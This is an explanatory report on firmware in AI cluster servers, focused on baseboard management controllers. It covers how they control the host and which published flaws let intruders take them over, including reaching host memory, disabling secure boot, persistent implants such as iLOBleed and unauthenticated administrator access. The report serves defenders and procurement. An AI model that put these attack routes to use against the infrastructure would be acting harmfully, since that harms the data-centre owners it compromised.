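# Baseboard management controllers and device firmware in AI clusters: what a state can verify or replace

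## The small computers inside an AI server

An AI server's main processors and memory, together called the host, run the owner's operating system and programs. The server also contains several dozen smaller processors and programmable chips that start the machine, regulate its power, connect it to the network and manage its GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI. Each of these smaller devices depends on firmware, which is software stored in or loaded into a hardware device to make it work, at a level beneath the operating system. The device's maker usually writes the firmware, installs it at the factory and later issues new builds as files. Each build is called an image, and many devices can run the same image.

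A state that buys thousands of these servers for a national AI project owns them. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, which describes the standard cluster design of the largest AI chip company, specifies that the customer owns and manages the hardware, even in someone else's commercial data centre. But the state's engineers did not write the firmware. They can read the source code for very little of it, and they cannot install a changed version on most devices. Anyone who controls the firmware could slow, corrupt or stop the project from a level that the owner's ordinary security tools do not reach, so it matters whether the state can find out what its servers run or replace it with its own software.

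### What carries firmware

A server in a cluster is usually called a node. NVIDIA's DGX B300, a current example, weighs 168 kilograms, draws about 14.5 kilowatts and holds eight GPUs. Most of its electronics sit on two sliding trays. The motherboard tray carries two Intel processors and their supporting parts, and the GPU tray carries the GPUs and the chips that link them.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets administrators run the server remotely. *Lights Out*, a 2026 conference talk by the security researcher HD Moore, describes it as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash storage, user accounts and Linux system. It works whenever the server has mains power, even when the host is off. According to NVIDIA, if fewer than three of the DGX B300's twelve power supplies work, the host will not boot and only the BMC remains available. Usually one company makes the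 BMC's chip and another writes its software. In the DGX B300, the BMC sits on a small replaceable module in the motherboard tray, and the GPU tray has a second BMC.

The BIOS, whose modern form is UEFI, is the firmware that starts the host's processors and loads the operating system. It sits in a flash chip on the motherboard. Server makers often license the code from a specialist firm and adapt it to each board. Its work is largely over once the operating system is running, but the operating system still runs under the conditions the BIOS set up.

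GPUs do the calculations that train and run AI models. NVIDIA designs the eight GPUs in this node and writes their firmware. The firmware runs on small control processors inside each GPU, which start the chip and manage its power and memory. Programs that the owner writes for the GPU run on its thousands of arithmetic units and do not change the firmware.

Training a large model takes thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results, and network adapters carry this traffic. The DGX B300 has eight NVIDIA ConnectX-8 adapters, each able to move 800 gigabits a second. They sit in the GPU tray and connect directly to the GPUs, so much of the cluster's data never passes through the host's processors. NVIDIA ships each adapter with the newest firmware it had qualified when it made the card.

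A data-processing unit (DPU) is a network adapter with its own processors and operating system, which handles networking, storage and security for the host. The node has two of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPUs, for the storage and management networks. A DPU is close to being a server in its own right. NVIDIA's *Appendix* on updating the previous generation, BlueField-2, gives separate instructions for a BMC and a root-of-trust chip on the card itself. (A root of trust is the hardware and fixed code that check or measure all later firmware, and that everything else trusts without a check.)

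Less obvious parts carry firmware too. Power supplies, storage drives and the switch chips that route data between components all contain small controllers. The boards also carry programmable logic chips, whose internal wiring the maker sets by loading a file. These chips handle jobs such as switching on the power rails in the right order.

### Counting one node

NVIDIA's *Viewing the Installed Firmware and Package Versions* reproduces the firmware list that the company's update tool generated for one DGX B300 server. Eight of its 70 lines list data stores on the GPUs, not programs. The other 62 list devices with firmware, which run 20 distinct images if each component's version number stands for one image.

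NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, also gives firmware versions for parts that are not on the list: the node's ten drives, an Intel network chip and the TPM, a security chip that stores keys and measurements for the host. These add twelve devices and four firmware images. The table groups all the devices and multiplies the counts by 12,500, the number of eight-GPU nodes in an illustrative cluster of 100,000 GPUs.

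| Component | Devices per node | Distinct images | Devices in 12,500 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 | 1 | 100,000 |
| ConnectX-8 network adapters | 8 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Auxiliary controllers for GPUs and adapters | 12 | 2 | 150,000 |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | 2 | 1 | 25,000 |
| BMCs (motherboard tray and GPU tray) | 2 | 2 | 25,000 |
| BIOS | 1 | 1 | 12,500 |
| Root-of-trust chips | 7 | 2 | 87,500 |
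| GPU-to-GPU switches and their management adapter | 3 | 2 | 37,500 |
| PCIe switches, which link chips inside the server | 2 | 2 | 25,000 |
| Programmable logic | 5 | 5 | 62,500 |
| Power supplies | 12 | 1 | 150,000 |
| Drives, TPM and Intel network chip | 12 | 4 | 150,000 |
| Total | 74 | 24 | 925,000 |

The row for the two DPUs is based on an inference. The tool labels them as ordinary network cards, but their version numbers belong to the series that the August guide gives for BlueField-3. The total is probably too low. If a BlueField-3 card has a BMC and a root-of-trust chip, as its predecessor does, the inventory omits four more devices per node, or 50,000 across the cluster. The total also excludes the cluster's external network switches, storage servers and cooling equipment.

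NVIDIA's larger systems have much the same proportions. An NVL72 is a rack in which 72 GPUs work as one machine. NVIDIA's *Vera Rubin NVL72 Update Examples*, which covers the newest generation, lists the inventory of one tray with four GPUs. Four of its 41 lines are GPU data stores, and the other 37 share only 13 version numbers. A rack has 18 such trays, so it has 666 of these entries, plus another 13 for each switch tray. For the preceding generation, the GB300, NVIDIA's *DGX GB300 Previous Releases* lists the current firmware of every compute tray, switch and power shelf in a release in just 23 entries. By NVIDIA's specification, a GB300 rack contains 72 GPUs, 36 host processors, 72 ConnectX-8 adapters, 18 DPUs and nine switches.

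### Who supplies the parts

A server contains firmware from several companies besides the one whose name is on it. In the DGX B300, the PCIe switches come from Broadcom, the power supplies from Delta and the larger set of drives from Micron. Some parts have more than one possible maker. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.1*, which covers the previous model, lists power supplies from Delta and LiteOn, drives from Samsung, Micron and Kioxia, and four firmware versions for the TPM. So 12,500 nodes delivered over several months may well contain more than 24 different firmware images, perhaps 30 or 40.

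Very few companies supply BMC chips. ASPEED Technology of Taiwan held 70 percent of the world market in November 2024, according to the Taipei Times (2024). Its lead seems to have lasted. In March 2026 the trade newspaper DIGITIMES still described ASPEED as dominating the sector, and ASPEED Technology (2026) calls itself the global leader. ASPEED designs the chips, and other companies make them. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company would make ASPEED's newest BMC, the AST2700.

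ASPEED's main rival, Nuvoton, is also Taiwanese. Liu (2026) reported in *Nuvoton expects BMC shipments to expand in 2027 as CSPs, startups join* that the company was winning cloud providers and startups as new customers. AI racks are one cause of the demand. In May 2026, DIGITIMES reported in an article on Nuvoton's sales that a rack held 120 BMC chips and that the number was rising.

The software on those chips comes from a somewhat wider group. American Megatrends (AMI) sells a package called MegaRAC, which many server makers use under their own brand. AMI's *NVIDIA GPGPU Accelerator Pack* (2024) advertises an add-on that manages up to 255 GPUs on one platform. OpenBMC is an open-source alternative that many server makers and cloud companies build on. Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Supermicro have their own product lines. In 2026, the security company runZero announced new flaws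 in BMC software. Its list of affected products included all of these, along with software from Fujitsu of Japan and H3C of China.

Assembly is the least concentrated step. Buyers spent $125 billion on servers in the last quarter of 2025, according to the market research firm IDC (Seminara and Fernandez, 2026). Contract manufacturers that sell directly to large customers took 53.2 percent of that, Dell 10.0 percent and Supermicro 9.3 percent. Each assembler chooses the boards, power supplies and BMC software, so two servers with identical GPUs can differ in much of the rest.

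### Few images, many devices

A large cluster therefore runs a few dozen images on nearly a million devices, and these two numbers belong to different problems.

An inspector has to check the safety of each firmware image only once. A team that has established what the GPU firmware does has done so for all 100,000 GPUs that are supposed to run it. The work may be very hard, but it does not grow with the size of the cluster, and several states could share the results. However, each new release has to be checked too. NVIDIA's sample inventory compares the server with update packages whose names carry dates from late October 2025. By the August 2026 guide, at least ten of the twenty images had newer versions, including those for both BMCs, the BIOS, the GPUs and the network adapters.

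Confirming that every device runs the inspected image would take 925,000 separate checks. At one minute per device, that is about 15,400 hours, or about eight working years for one person. Sampling helps only against widespread tampering. If an intruder has altered ten of the 100,000 GPUs, an inspector who picks 3,000 at random and examines each perfectly has about one chance in four of finding at least one of the ten. A device that passes today may also run different firmware next month, because new firmware can be installed through the BMC or the host's operating system, as NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* describes.

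Checking that a device runs genuine firmware and studying the official image for malicious code catch different attacks. If someone on the maker's development team hides malicious code in the official image, every device that runs it will pass the check for genuine firmware. Studying the image could reveal that code, but even the most thorough study would not show that someone had opened a crate in a warehouse and changed one BMC.

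Whether the owner can install different firmware depends more on permission than on knowledge, because most of these devices accept only images that carry the maker's digital signature. A state might therefore know exactly what its network adapters run but have no way to change it. It might also have the right to load its own BMC software but be unable to tell whether every BMC had installed it.

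### What makes firmware opaque

People who call firmware opaque can mean any of three things, and a remedy for one often leaves the others untouched.

They may mean that the source code is closed. The maker delivers machine code, the instructions that the chip executes, and keeps the readable code that its programmers wrote. Inspection is then slow but possible. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's own attack researchers took apart a widely used AMI firmware image without its source code and found 18 vulnerabilities. NVIDIA's own servers used this firmware. A company can evidently sell a system whose firmware its own testers have to study without the source code, which suggests that a buyer cannot count on its supplier to explain everything in the system.

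They may instead mean that the owner cannot change the code, which can be true even when the source is public. A server maker can build its BMC software from OpenBMC, whose source anyone can read, and still design the board to reject any image that lacks the maker's signature. An owner who finds a fault in the public code and writes a fix must then wait for the maker to issue it.

Or they may mean that the owner can learn what a device contains only by querying the device. The DGX B300 inventory is an ordinary example. The administrator runs a command that logs in to the BMC, and the BMC returns a list of versions that it has gathered from the components or, for its own entry, supplied itself. This process does not inspect the chips' contents directly. For some parts, a technician can do so by attaching a reader to the separate flash chip that stores the image, but that means opening the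 server and working one board at a time, and it does not work for firmware stored inside the processor it controls.

Malicious firmware can exploit this dependence. Moore cites iLOBleed, an implant (malicious code hidden in a device) that researchers found in the BMCs of HPE servers and described in 2021. When administrators tried to upgrade the firmware, the implant simulated the upgrade and stayed in place, and the version number they saw came from the same compromised controller.

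## How a baseboard management controller controls its server

Server makers include a BMC so that an administrator can do remotely almost anything a technician could do at the machine. Anyone who takes over the BMC gets the same powers. Displaying false version numbers, as the iLOBleed implant did, is one of the lesser things an attacker can do with them.

### A computer of its own

ServeTheHome, a website about server hardware, compares a BMC to a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, placed inside a larger machine to control it. The comparison is about right for computing power. Supermicro says its recent servers use ASPEED's AST2600 chip, which has two Arm Cortex-A7 cores, a type common in inexpensive phones of the early 2010s. *PMFault* (2023) read the BMC's flash chip directly on an older Supermicro board and found five partitions, one of which held a Linux system. Supermicro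 had neither encrypted nor signed the firmware.

The BMC has its own user accounts, so an administrator's password for the host does not normally work on it. It accepts commands through two standard interfaces, the older IPMI and the newer Redfish. OpenBMC's *Network Security Considerations* explains that OpenBMC uses a single web server to provide Redfish, the host's remote screen and keyboard, virtual disks and the host's text console. One login can therefore be enough for all of them.

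The BMC influences the server through its wiring. The Open Compute Project's *RunBMC Daughterboard Card Design Specification* is a standard for putting the BMC on a small plug-in card. It includes connections, each with an ordinary purpose, to the host's flash interface, USB, a network adapter and JTAG, the port engineers use to debug chips.

### From plugging in to a running operating system

When a technician plugs in the server, standby power starts the BMC while the host is still off. Once the BMC has loaded a small Linux system, administrators can log in over the network, read the sensors and switch the host on or off. Moore notes that the BMC is reachable before any host software has run.

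The BMC can also change the BIOS at this stage, since many servers accept firmware updates with the host off. NVIDIA's attack researchers found an interface in AMI's BMC software that let the BMC read and write the host's BIOS flash chip directly. They used it to turn off secure boot, the start-up process in which each stage runs the next only if its digital signature is valid. They did this by changing a stored setting rather than the BIOS code. Altered code would still have to pass any signature check the board itself makes, but changing a setting that controls whether later checks happen may be just as useful to an intruder.

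Once the host has power, its BIOS looks for disks to start from. The BMC can present a file from a remote administrator as one of these disks, over an internal USB connection. Operators use this to install an operating system on an empty server in another city. Dell's BMCs also routinely supply volumes containing management programs, which the host's processor runs before any operating system loads. Moore describes this as part of the normal design, and points out that an intruder who controlled the BMC would control the contents of those volumes.

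The remote screen and keyboard work throughout, including while the host starts up. The BMC captures the host's video output and acts as a USB keyboard, so the host handles remote typing like local typing. NVIDIA's researchers used this to change the host's start-up options and get a command line without a host password. Secure boot was off on that machine, but the researchers judged that if it had been on, they could have turned it off through the BMC unless a password protected the BIOS settings.

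Once the operating system has started, login screens and passwords limit what someone can do by typing. Two other routes bypass these controls, though how each works varies between servers.

One consists of slow side connections to the processor, through which the BMC reads temperatures and error records. On some servers with AMD processors, the BMC can also lower the processor's power and speed limits or slow the memory. Moore found that six vendors' firmware lists the relevant command as open to ordinary user accounts, not just administrators. Someone with such an account might slow down a node without touching the host's software. *PMFault* showed that an intruder in the BMC could permanently damage the processor through a related connection to the regulator that sets the processor's voltage.

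The other route is direct memory access (DMA), a device's ability to read and write the host's memory without going through the host's processor. HPE's iLO 4, a BMC from the 2010s, has a 16-megabyte window onto host memory, and the host's operating system cannot detect when the BMC uses it. In 2019, the researchers Czarny, Gazet and Guinet used this access to recover the NotPetya malware's encryption keys from a locked server. Other researchers reported similar access on Dell's BMCs that year. Moore found DMA harder on Supermicro boards with ASPEED chips, where it requires a restart of the host and the host's memory protection can block it. An owner therefore cannot assume that every BMC can read an AI model's weights or training data from memory, but would have to check each server model to rule it out.

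Moore's inventory of IPMI commands that affect or observe the host has 1,498 entries, covering 34 product generations from 19 vendors.

| What the commands reach | Examples | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and firmware directly | Processor registers, host memory, BIOS flash | 252 |
| Start-up configuration | Boot order, BIOS passwords | 405 |
| Records of the host's state | Crash data, details of memory modules | 381 |
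| Ordinary operation | Screen, keyboard, virtual disks, power | 460 |

No server offers all of these. Individual makers added many of them, so an owner cannot tell from the IPMI standard which ones a particular BMC accepts.

### Commands from the host to the BMC

The host can also control the BMC. Most servers have a slow internal connection, usually of a type called KCS, over which host software can send IPMI commands to the BMC, typically without a BMC password. Oracle's *Avoid Unauthenticated Host KCS Device Access* warns that a host user with access to this connection can create BMC accounts, change their passwords and act as a BMC administrator. Operating systems normally reserve that access for their own administrators, but an intruder who has taken over the host has it too. Moore found that OpenBMC gives every command that arrives this way administrator rights unless the server's maker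 has turned on an optional filter.

Password-free access from the host persists because people use it. DMTF, the industry body that maintains Redfish, designed this newer interface to require a user name and password every time. DMTF's *Redfish Local Host Authentication Security Options* (2020) reports that many users relied on password-free access and were reluctant to adopt Redfish without it. DMTF then added an optional substitute. Its *Redfish Host Interface Specification* lets host software ask the BMC for a temporary account. The account works only over the internal connection and disappears when the host or the BMC restarts, but the host can use it to create a permanent one. The specification states that anyone with administrator rights on the host can do this, and recommends the feature only for setting up new machines. Lenovo's BMCs offer such an account, according to the company's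 *GET – HostBootStrap account properties*.

An attacker who breaks into the host can therefore break into the BMC without sending any traffic over the management network, which administrators use to reach the BMCs. Moore reports that some companies that rent out whole servers disable the internal channel for this reason. According to Oracle's guide, owners of its servers cannot disable the channel because the company follows the IPMI standard.

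Other components can also reach the BMC, which exchanges messages with network adapters, power supplies and GPU boards over a bus inside the server. According to Moore, they need no credential other than a connection to that bus. A network adapter with malicious firmware would already be connected.

### Shared network ports

Ideally the management network is separate from the one that carries the cluster's work, so that someone who breaks into a training job cannot reach the BMCs. This separation depends partly on a setting in each server.

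A dedicated port gives the BMC its own socket and cable, which a technician can connect to a separate switch. With a shared port, the BMC sends its traffic through the host's network adapter, which identifies packets for the BMC by their hardware address. Thomas-Krenn's *Remote management Supermicro X12 and H12 Motherboards* describes a third setting, failover, in which the BMC uses its own port if that port has a live connection and the host's port otherwise.

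A BMC in shared mode uses the host's network cable and sits behind firewall rules written for the host, even if the network diagram shows BMCs and hosts on separate networks. Unplugging the management cable does not disconnect the BMC. Supermicro's *IPMI Firmware Security* (2014) warned customers that the BMC remains accessible through the shared port. In failover mode, unplugging the management cable causes the BMC to switch to that port.

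This happens by accident in real clusters. HPE's *Check the BMC Failover Mode*, part of the manual for its Cray supercomputer software, tells administrators to turn failover off on BMCs made by Gigabyte, because with failover on, some request an address on the wrong network and cannot get back to the right one. Failover is Gigabyte's default, so the problem can return after a firmware upgrade or a reset. Other makers choose more cautious defaults. Lenovo's *Network settings*, for example, gives the default as the dedicated port with no failover. On several makers' servers, however, an IPMI command can change the mode. Moore lists Dell, Lenovo and Cisco as requiring administrator rights for this command, and Huawei as requiring only the lower operator level. An intruder who gained those rights from the host might be able to move the BMC onto the host's network, whatever mode the owner had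 chosen.

### What survives a clean installation

After a break-in, the usual remedy is to erase the disks and reinstall the operating system. This does not change the contents of the BMC's flash chip, which holds its firmware, settings and accounts, and neither does replacing the disks. A BMC account that an intruder created from the host before the clean-up would still exist afterwards, even if the intruder had not altered the firmware.

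Checks on the host's firmware miss this too. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) presents Bolted, a system that lets customers who rent whole servers verify the main processor's firmware. The paper lists BMCs, along with some GPUs, network adapters and drives, among the places where malicious firmware would remain outside Bolted's protection.

The best-known real case is iLOBleed, an implant that the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz reported on 28 December 2021. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), the firm had investigated several incidents since 2020 in which intruders hid in the BMCs of HPE servers belonging to Iranian organisations. The intruders had disguised the implant as a module of HPE's firmware. It erased the server's disks repeatedly. Amnpardaz suggested that the intruders wanted to destroy the data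 again if an administrator reinstalled the system.

The implant's makers faked firmware upgrades but overlooked HPE's redesign of the login page. *The iLOBleed Implant*, by the American firmware security company Eclypsium, reproduces a fake page that showed the version number 2.55 in the visual style of version 2.30. Padvish, Amnpardaz's product brand, now offers a more dependable test. Its tool, described in Padvish's *What is iLO?*, extracts a copy of the firmware and compares it with a list of genuine images.

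Amnpardaz did not identify the intruders or establish how they first installed the implant. The intruders may have exploited old flaws in the BMC over the network, or reached it from a host they had already taken over. Nearly all the published detail comes from Amnpardaz, though HPE (2022) responded in an advisory that iLO 4 was vulnerable through a flaw the company had patched in 2017, and that the next generation, iLO 5, was not affected. Eclypsium warned that iLO 5 could still be at risk if someone could reinstall older firmware on it. Both may be right, since HPE was writing about one particular flaw.

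iLOBleed is good evidence that someone has used a BMC for repeated sabotage and kept administrators from removing the implant with an ordinary upgrade. HPE now sells iLO 8, though, so the case is poor evidence about the servers a state would buy today. Amnpardaz thought the intruders made a mistake by wiping disks, because that invited an investigation. An implant that only slowed a server or copied its data would have given the owner less reason to look.

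Operators can physically replace the BMC on some machines. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's NVL72 largely follows a standard that puts the BMC on a plug-in module, so an operator can change it without replacing the motherboard. Replacing the module removes an implant stored in the BMC's own flash, but it would not undo changes the implant had already made to the BIOS.

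### Why clusters keep their BMCs

An owner worried about these risks might reasonably remove the BMCs in a small office, or leave them permanently disconnected, but doing so in a large cluster would make routine changes very slow. Suppose a technician in the illustrative cluster of 12,500 nodes needs 15 minutes to walk to a node, attach a screen and keyboard, and change one BIOS setting. Changing the setting on every node would take about 3,100 hours, more than a year and a half of one person's work. A program can send the same change to every node at once through the BMCs.

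Cluster software also relies on BMCs. HPE's *Change River BMC Credentials* tells administrators to replace the factory password on each BMC with the one the management software uses, so that the software can log in to all of them. Without that access, operators would need another way to restart a node that had stopped responding or to install an operating system on a blank one. Some server designs have no conventional BMC and need something else to do its work.

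Security is another argument for keeping it. Many people run programs on a shared supercomputer, and some may gain administrator rights on a node. *Modernizing the HPC System Software Stack* (2020) recommends making BIOS and BMC firmware and settings writable only through the BMC, so that these users cannot alter them. It also suggests delivering passwords and system files to the nodes through the BMC, out of users' reach. However, making the BMC the only way to change the firmware leaves the owner more dependent on the BMC's own software being sound.

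## Published flaws in baseboard management controller software

Researchers have published flaws in BMC software steadily since 2013, and some of the oldest still affect tens of thousands of machines. A published flaw normally has a CVE number, which makers and owners use to identify it, and a severity score of up to 10. The worst flaws let an intruder become a BMC administrator without a password and then do anything to the host that the BMC can do.

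### A flaw in the IPMI standard

IPMI 2.0 requires a BMC to authenticate itself before the administrator logging in has done so. The BMC does this by sending a code computed from the account's password and from values the other side already has. Anyone who can reach the BMC and name a valid account can collect this code, test passwords against it on their own computers, and log in once one matches. Testing passwords this way causes no failed logins on the BMC.

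The security researcher Dan Farmer published this flaw, CVE-2013-4786, in 2013. Makers cannot remove it and still follow the standard. Moore points out that the BMC must also store every IPMI password in a recoverable form, because it needs the actual password to compute the code. If a cluster's management software uses one password for all its BMCs, an intruder who reads one BMC's storage may be able to log in to the rest.

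Farmer also reported an IPMI option that turns authentication off, and some BMCs accept logins with an empty user name. Owners can disable both. Moore's internet scan, presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, found 40,634 hosts that answered IPMI requests. Of these, 1.7 percent completed a session with authentication off, 18.7 percent accepted an empty user name, and 59.4 percent sent the password code to anyone who requested it.

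### Mistakes in the makers' code and chips

Most other flaws come from errors in particular products. For example, according to runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities*, the password-change function in Cisco's BMC software handled requests incorrectly, so an intruder without an account could change any user's password, including an administrator's. This flaw, CVE-2026-20093, has a severity score of 9.8.

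Some makers put the same key or password in every copy of their firmware, so anyone who extracts it from one image can use it against every device that runs that image. Moore found that Huawei's openUBMC software had a default key that gave full administrator rights over SNMP, a protocol for monitoring devices. Resetting the administrator's password did not change the key. Moore's scan also found 13,669 hosts that used a private encryption key anyone could read in the maker's published firmware.

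Other flaws are memory errors, in which a program copies more data into a space than it can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. This may let an intruder run their own code. The danger is greatest in code that handles input before login. Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* describes such an error, CVE-2024-36435, in the web server of the company's BMCs. The server failed to check its input, and a user could reach the faulty code without logging in. Alexander Tereshkin of NVIDIA's attack research team found the error.

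Command injection occurs when software runs part of a user's input as a command. Moore's Black Hat slides list three cases in BMC web interfaces. One required an administrator's login, one an operator's, and one no login. In *BMC&C* (July 2023), Eclypsium disclosed a cruder flaw in AMI's software, a function that accepted program code and ran it with full rights on the BMC. AMI's developers meant it for development only, but it was on by default in finished products (CVE-2023-34330).

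The last class of flaw is in the chips. ASPEED's AST2400 and AST2500 came with several internal connections, or bridges, open to the host. An intruder with administrator rights on the host could use them to read and change all of the BMC's memory without a BMC account. Researchers disclosed this in January 2019 as CVE-2019-6260. A server maker can close the bridges in firmware, but Moore notes that affected parts continued to ship for years. Moore's slides for DEF CON, another security conference in August 2026, also list the AST2600, the chip in Supermicro's recent servers, as shipping with open bridges.

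### NVIDIA's study of AMI's firmware

NVIDIA's attack researchers showed how flaws like these combine in a study of AMI's BMC software presented in 2023. They found 18 vulnerabilities without the source code and wrote nine working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in.

NVIDIA describes several ways into the BMC. The time the BMC took to answer a login attempt revealed which user names were valid, and the IPMI flaw then supplied the password code for those accounts. The software encrypted its stored passwords but kept the keys beside them, and a function open to logged-in users let the researchers read the whole user database. Another function let them read and change the memory of a running management program. The most serious flaw was a memory error in the login code, which let them run their own code on the BMC without a password. From the BMC they reached the host through the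 remote keyboard and the BIOS flash chip. The host's disk was unencrypted and still held firmware update files, which the researchers used to study the BMC further.

The researchers also listed protections that they considered standard in modern systems and that AMI's firmware lacked.

| Missing protection | What it does |
|---|---|
| Data execution prevention for the stack | Stops the processor from running data in a program's temporary storage as if it were code |
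| Stack cookies | Place a known value in memory, so that the program notices when an overflow has overwritten it |
| Address space layout randomisation | Loads programs at unpredictable addresses, so that an intruder cannot know where to aim |
| Control-flow integrity | Checks that a program jumps only to places its developers intended |
| Sandboxing | Limits what an intruder can reach after taking over one program |

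Together, these would have made the memory error much harder to exploit, though none would have corrected the programming errors. A buyer could reasonably ask for them in a contract, and could check the firmware image for most of them without the source code.

AMI fixed the flaws after NVIDIA reported them. NVIDIA issued its own CVE numbers without waiting for AMI's, so that its customers could act sooner.

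### CVE-2024-54085, a flaw that intruders used

The best-known BMC flaw of recent years is also in AMI's MegaRAC software. Its history starts with a ransomware attack on the server maker Gigabyte, in which criminals stole and published confidential files, including AMI source code. Eclypsium learned of the leak in August 2022, when the files had been on the leak site for more than a year, and searched the code for flaws because others might be doing the same. By July 2023, Eclypsium had disclosed seven flaws.

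One of the seven involved the internal connection between the host and the BMC, which on some servers needs no password. AMI's software did not properly check where a request came from, so an intruder on the network could pose as the host. AMI released a fix. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* reported that the fix had worked but that a new flaw with much the same effect had appeared. Eclypsium could not tell whether the fix had been incomplete or a change elsewhere in the software had caused the new flaw.

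The new flaw, CVE-2024-54085, allowed an intruder with no password to create an administrator account and then control the server remotely. Eclypsium gave it the maximum severity score of 10.0 for BMCs open to the internet, and 9.6 for those that only a neighbouring network can reach. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw on a physical HPE Cray XD670 server, in an emulated Asus server and by reading the code of an ASRockRack product. About 1,000 possibly vulnerable BMCs were reachable from the internet at the time.

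#### From AMI to the owner

AMI released its patches on 11 March 2025, according to The Hacker News (2025), but every server maker that uses MegaRAC had to add the fix to its own version and publish an update before owners could install it. Eclypsium estimated that the flaw affected more than a dozen manufacturers. Owners then had to find out that their servers were affected, obtain the right firmware image and take each server out of service to install it.

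The first of these steps can be difficult, because the maker may not mention AMI anywhere on the product. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists at least nine NetApp products as affected, and few of their owners would have known to look for an AMI notice. Eclypsium warned that even new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware, so a state could receive servers with a flaw that AMI had fixed months earlier.

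*IPMI*, an early critique by Farmer, complained that owners could not apply fixes themselves because BMCs would run only proprietary images signed by the maker. That claim was too broad, since some older BMCs accepted unsigned images, but makers have since added signature checks to more products.

#### What is known about the attacks

In March 2025 Eclypsium knew of no attacks that used the flaw. On 25 June the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, or CISA, added it to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that intruders are known to have exploited. Federal agencies had until 16 July to apply a fix or other protection, or to stop using the product.

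CISA cited "evidence of active exploitation" but did not identify the attackers or victims, or say how many servers were involved or what the intruders did with them. The listing shows little more than that someone used the flaw within about fifteen weeks of AMI's patch.

Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue and argues that state-backed groups probably already see BMCs as a way to disrupt AI data centres. That may well be true, but Eclypsium gives no example of it, and it uses the same article to offer its services for finding and repairing vulnerable BMCs. Intruders had exploited BMC flaws before. Moore's Black Hat slides date the use of an HPE flaw and a ransomware campaign to 2017 and 2018, and iLOBleed was public by the end of 2021.

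### The "Lights Out" findings

The largest published survey of BMC flaws is Moore's. Over about a month in the summer of 2026, Moore's team made heavy use of AI models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors. Moore's Black Hat slides list 123 confirmed findings in products from 31 vendors, and Moore rated nine of the findings critical and 14 high. The team had drafted 35 advisories to eight vendors.

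The 123 findings cover remote management equipment in general, and 20 of them are in products from Lantronix and Eaton, whose devices in the study include serial consoles and power equipment. Most of the 123 require a valid login and would help an intruder who already had a BMC account to gain more rights or to stay in place after a restart. The team ran its code on physical servers from only two vendors and relied on emulation and analysis of the firmware for much of the rest.

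At least one flaw the project discovered, in Lenovo's firmware, already had a CVE number from 2024, according to *CVE-2024-38508, an N-day story* on runZero's blog (todb, 2026).

The most serious results are four chains of flaws, in three vendors' software, that give an intruder with no account full administrator rights. Several of the underlying errors concern the steps of an IPMI login, which the standard requires the BMC to complete in order. Moore found software that did not detect a missing step, or a step repeated in a session that was already open. Going beyond administrator rights was harder, and Moore's slides describe replacing the BMC's firmware as tough and moving from there to the host as tougher still.

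#### How many machines are open

Moore's team also estimated how many devices an intruder could take over easily, before and after counting the new flaws. The slides for Black Hat and DEF CON define easy takeover differently.

| Measure | Slides | Public internet | Internal sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credential needed, flaws known before | Black Hat | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| No credential needed, new flaws included | Black Hat | 22.9% | 29.2% |
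| "Trivial exploitation", before | DEF CON | 8% | 12% |
| "Trivial exploitation", after | DEF CON | 21% | 30% |

The Black Hat figures cover devices that an intruder could enter without any credential, out of 125,430 on the internet and 130,448 on internal networks. The DEF CON figures start higher because they also include devices with default or weak passwords. Neither set includes every BMC that reveals its password hash through the IPMI flaw. In the Black Hat count, those BMCs made up 18.6 percent of the internet devices and 47.4 percent of the internal ones.

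Internal networks look worse on every line of the table, partly because of the method. About 22 percent of the internet addresses belonged to decoys, fake devices that researchers put online to attract and study intruders. Moore included the decoys in the total without testing them. Without them, about 29 percent of internet devices would be open when the new flaws are counted, the same as in the internal sample. With only the previously known flaws counted, the share would be about 2.5 percent, still well below the internal 8.3 percent. Moore attributes the lower internet rates to survivor bias, because easy targets on the public internet do not last long.

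The internal sample came from customers of runZero (Kerner, 2026, *Out of band, out of mind*), which sells software that finds exposed devices. These companies may not be typical, but their networks resemble a private cluster more than the public internet does. The sample suggests that many owners have relied on a firewall and left the BMCs behind it open.

### OpenBMC and BlueField-3

New AI servers often use OpenBMC, so its flaws matter more to a state buying servers today than flaws in an old HPE product. Moore calls OpenBMC the apparent future of BMC software, in slides that list Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and H3C among the companies that build on it.

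In 2021 Google's security researchers found a maximum-severity flaw in OpenBMC's code for handling IPMI over the network. It let an intruder become an administrator without a password, and the project fixed it. On 15 September 2026, Moore's company disclosed critical new flaws in OpenBMC's IPMI software, including a login bypass and a way to gain more rights. The slides from August describe two of the weaknesses in OpenBMC. The software could check a login against a leftover default value instead of the user's password, and it did not tie an open session firmly enough to the account that started it.

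This code was already open source when Moore's team read it, which made its flaws easier to find and correct but did not ensure that anyone had checked for them.

Both sets of slides also include NVIDIA's BlueField-3, the DPU in the DGX B300, in charts that trace how far an intruder could get on each of seven products or product families, from a first session to control of the host. The list of affected software in runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* names OpenBMC but not BlueField-3. Since NVIDIA builds on OpenBMC, the card's own BMC may have inherited some of the OpenBMC flaws. An owner has good reason to ask NVIDIA about this, but BlueField-3's inclusion in the charts does not prove that an intruder can get from the card into the host.

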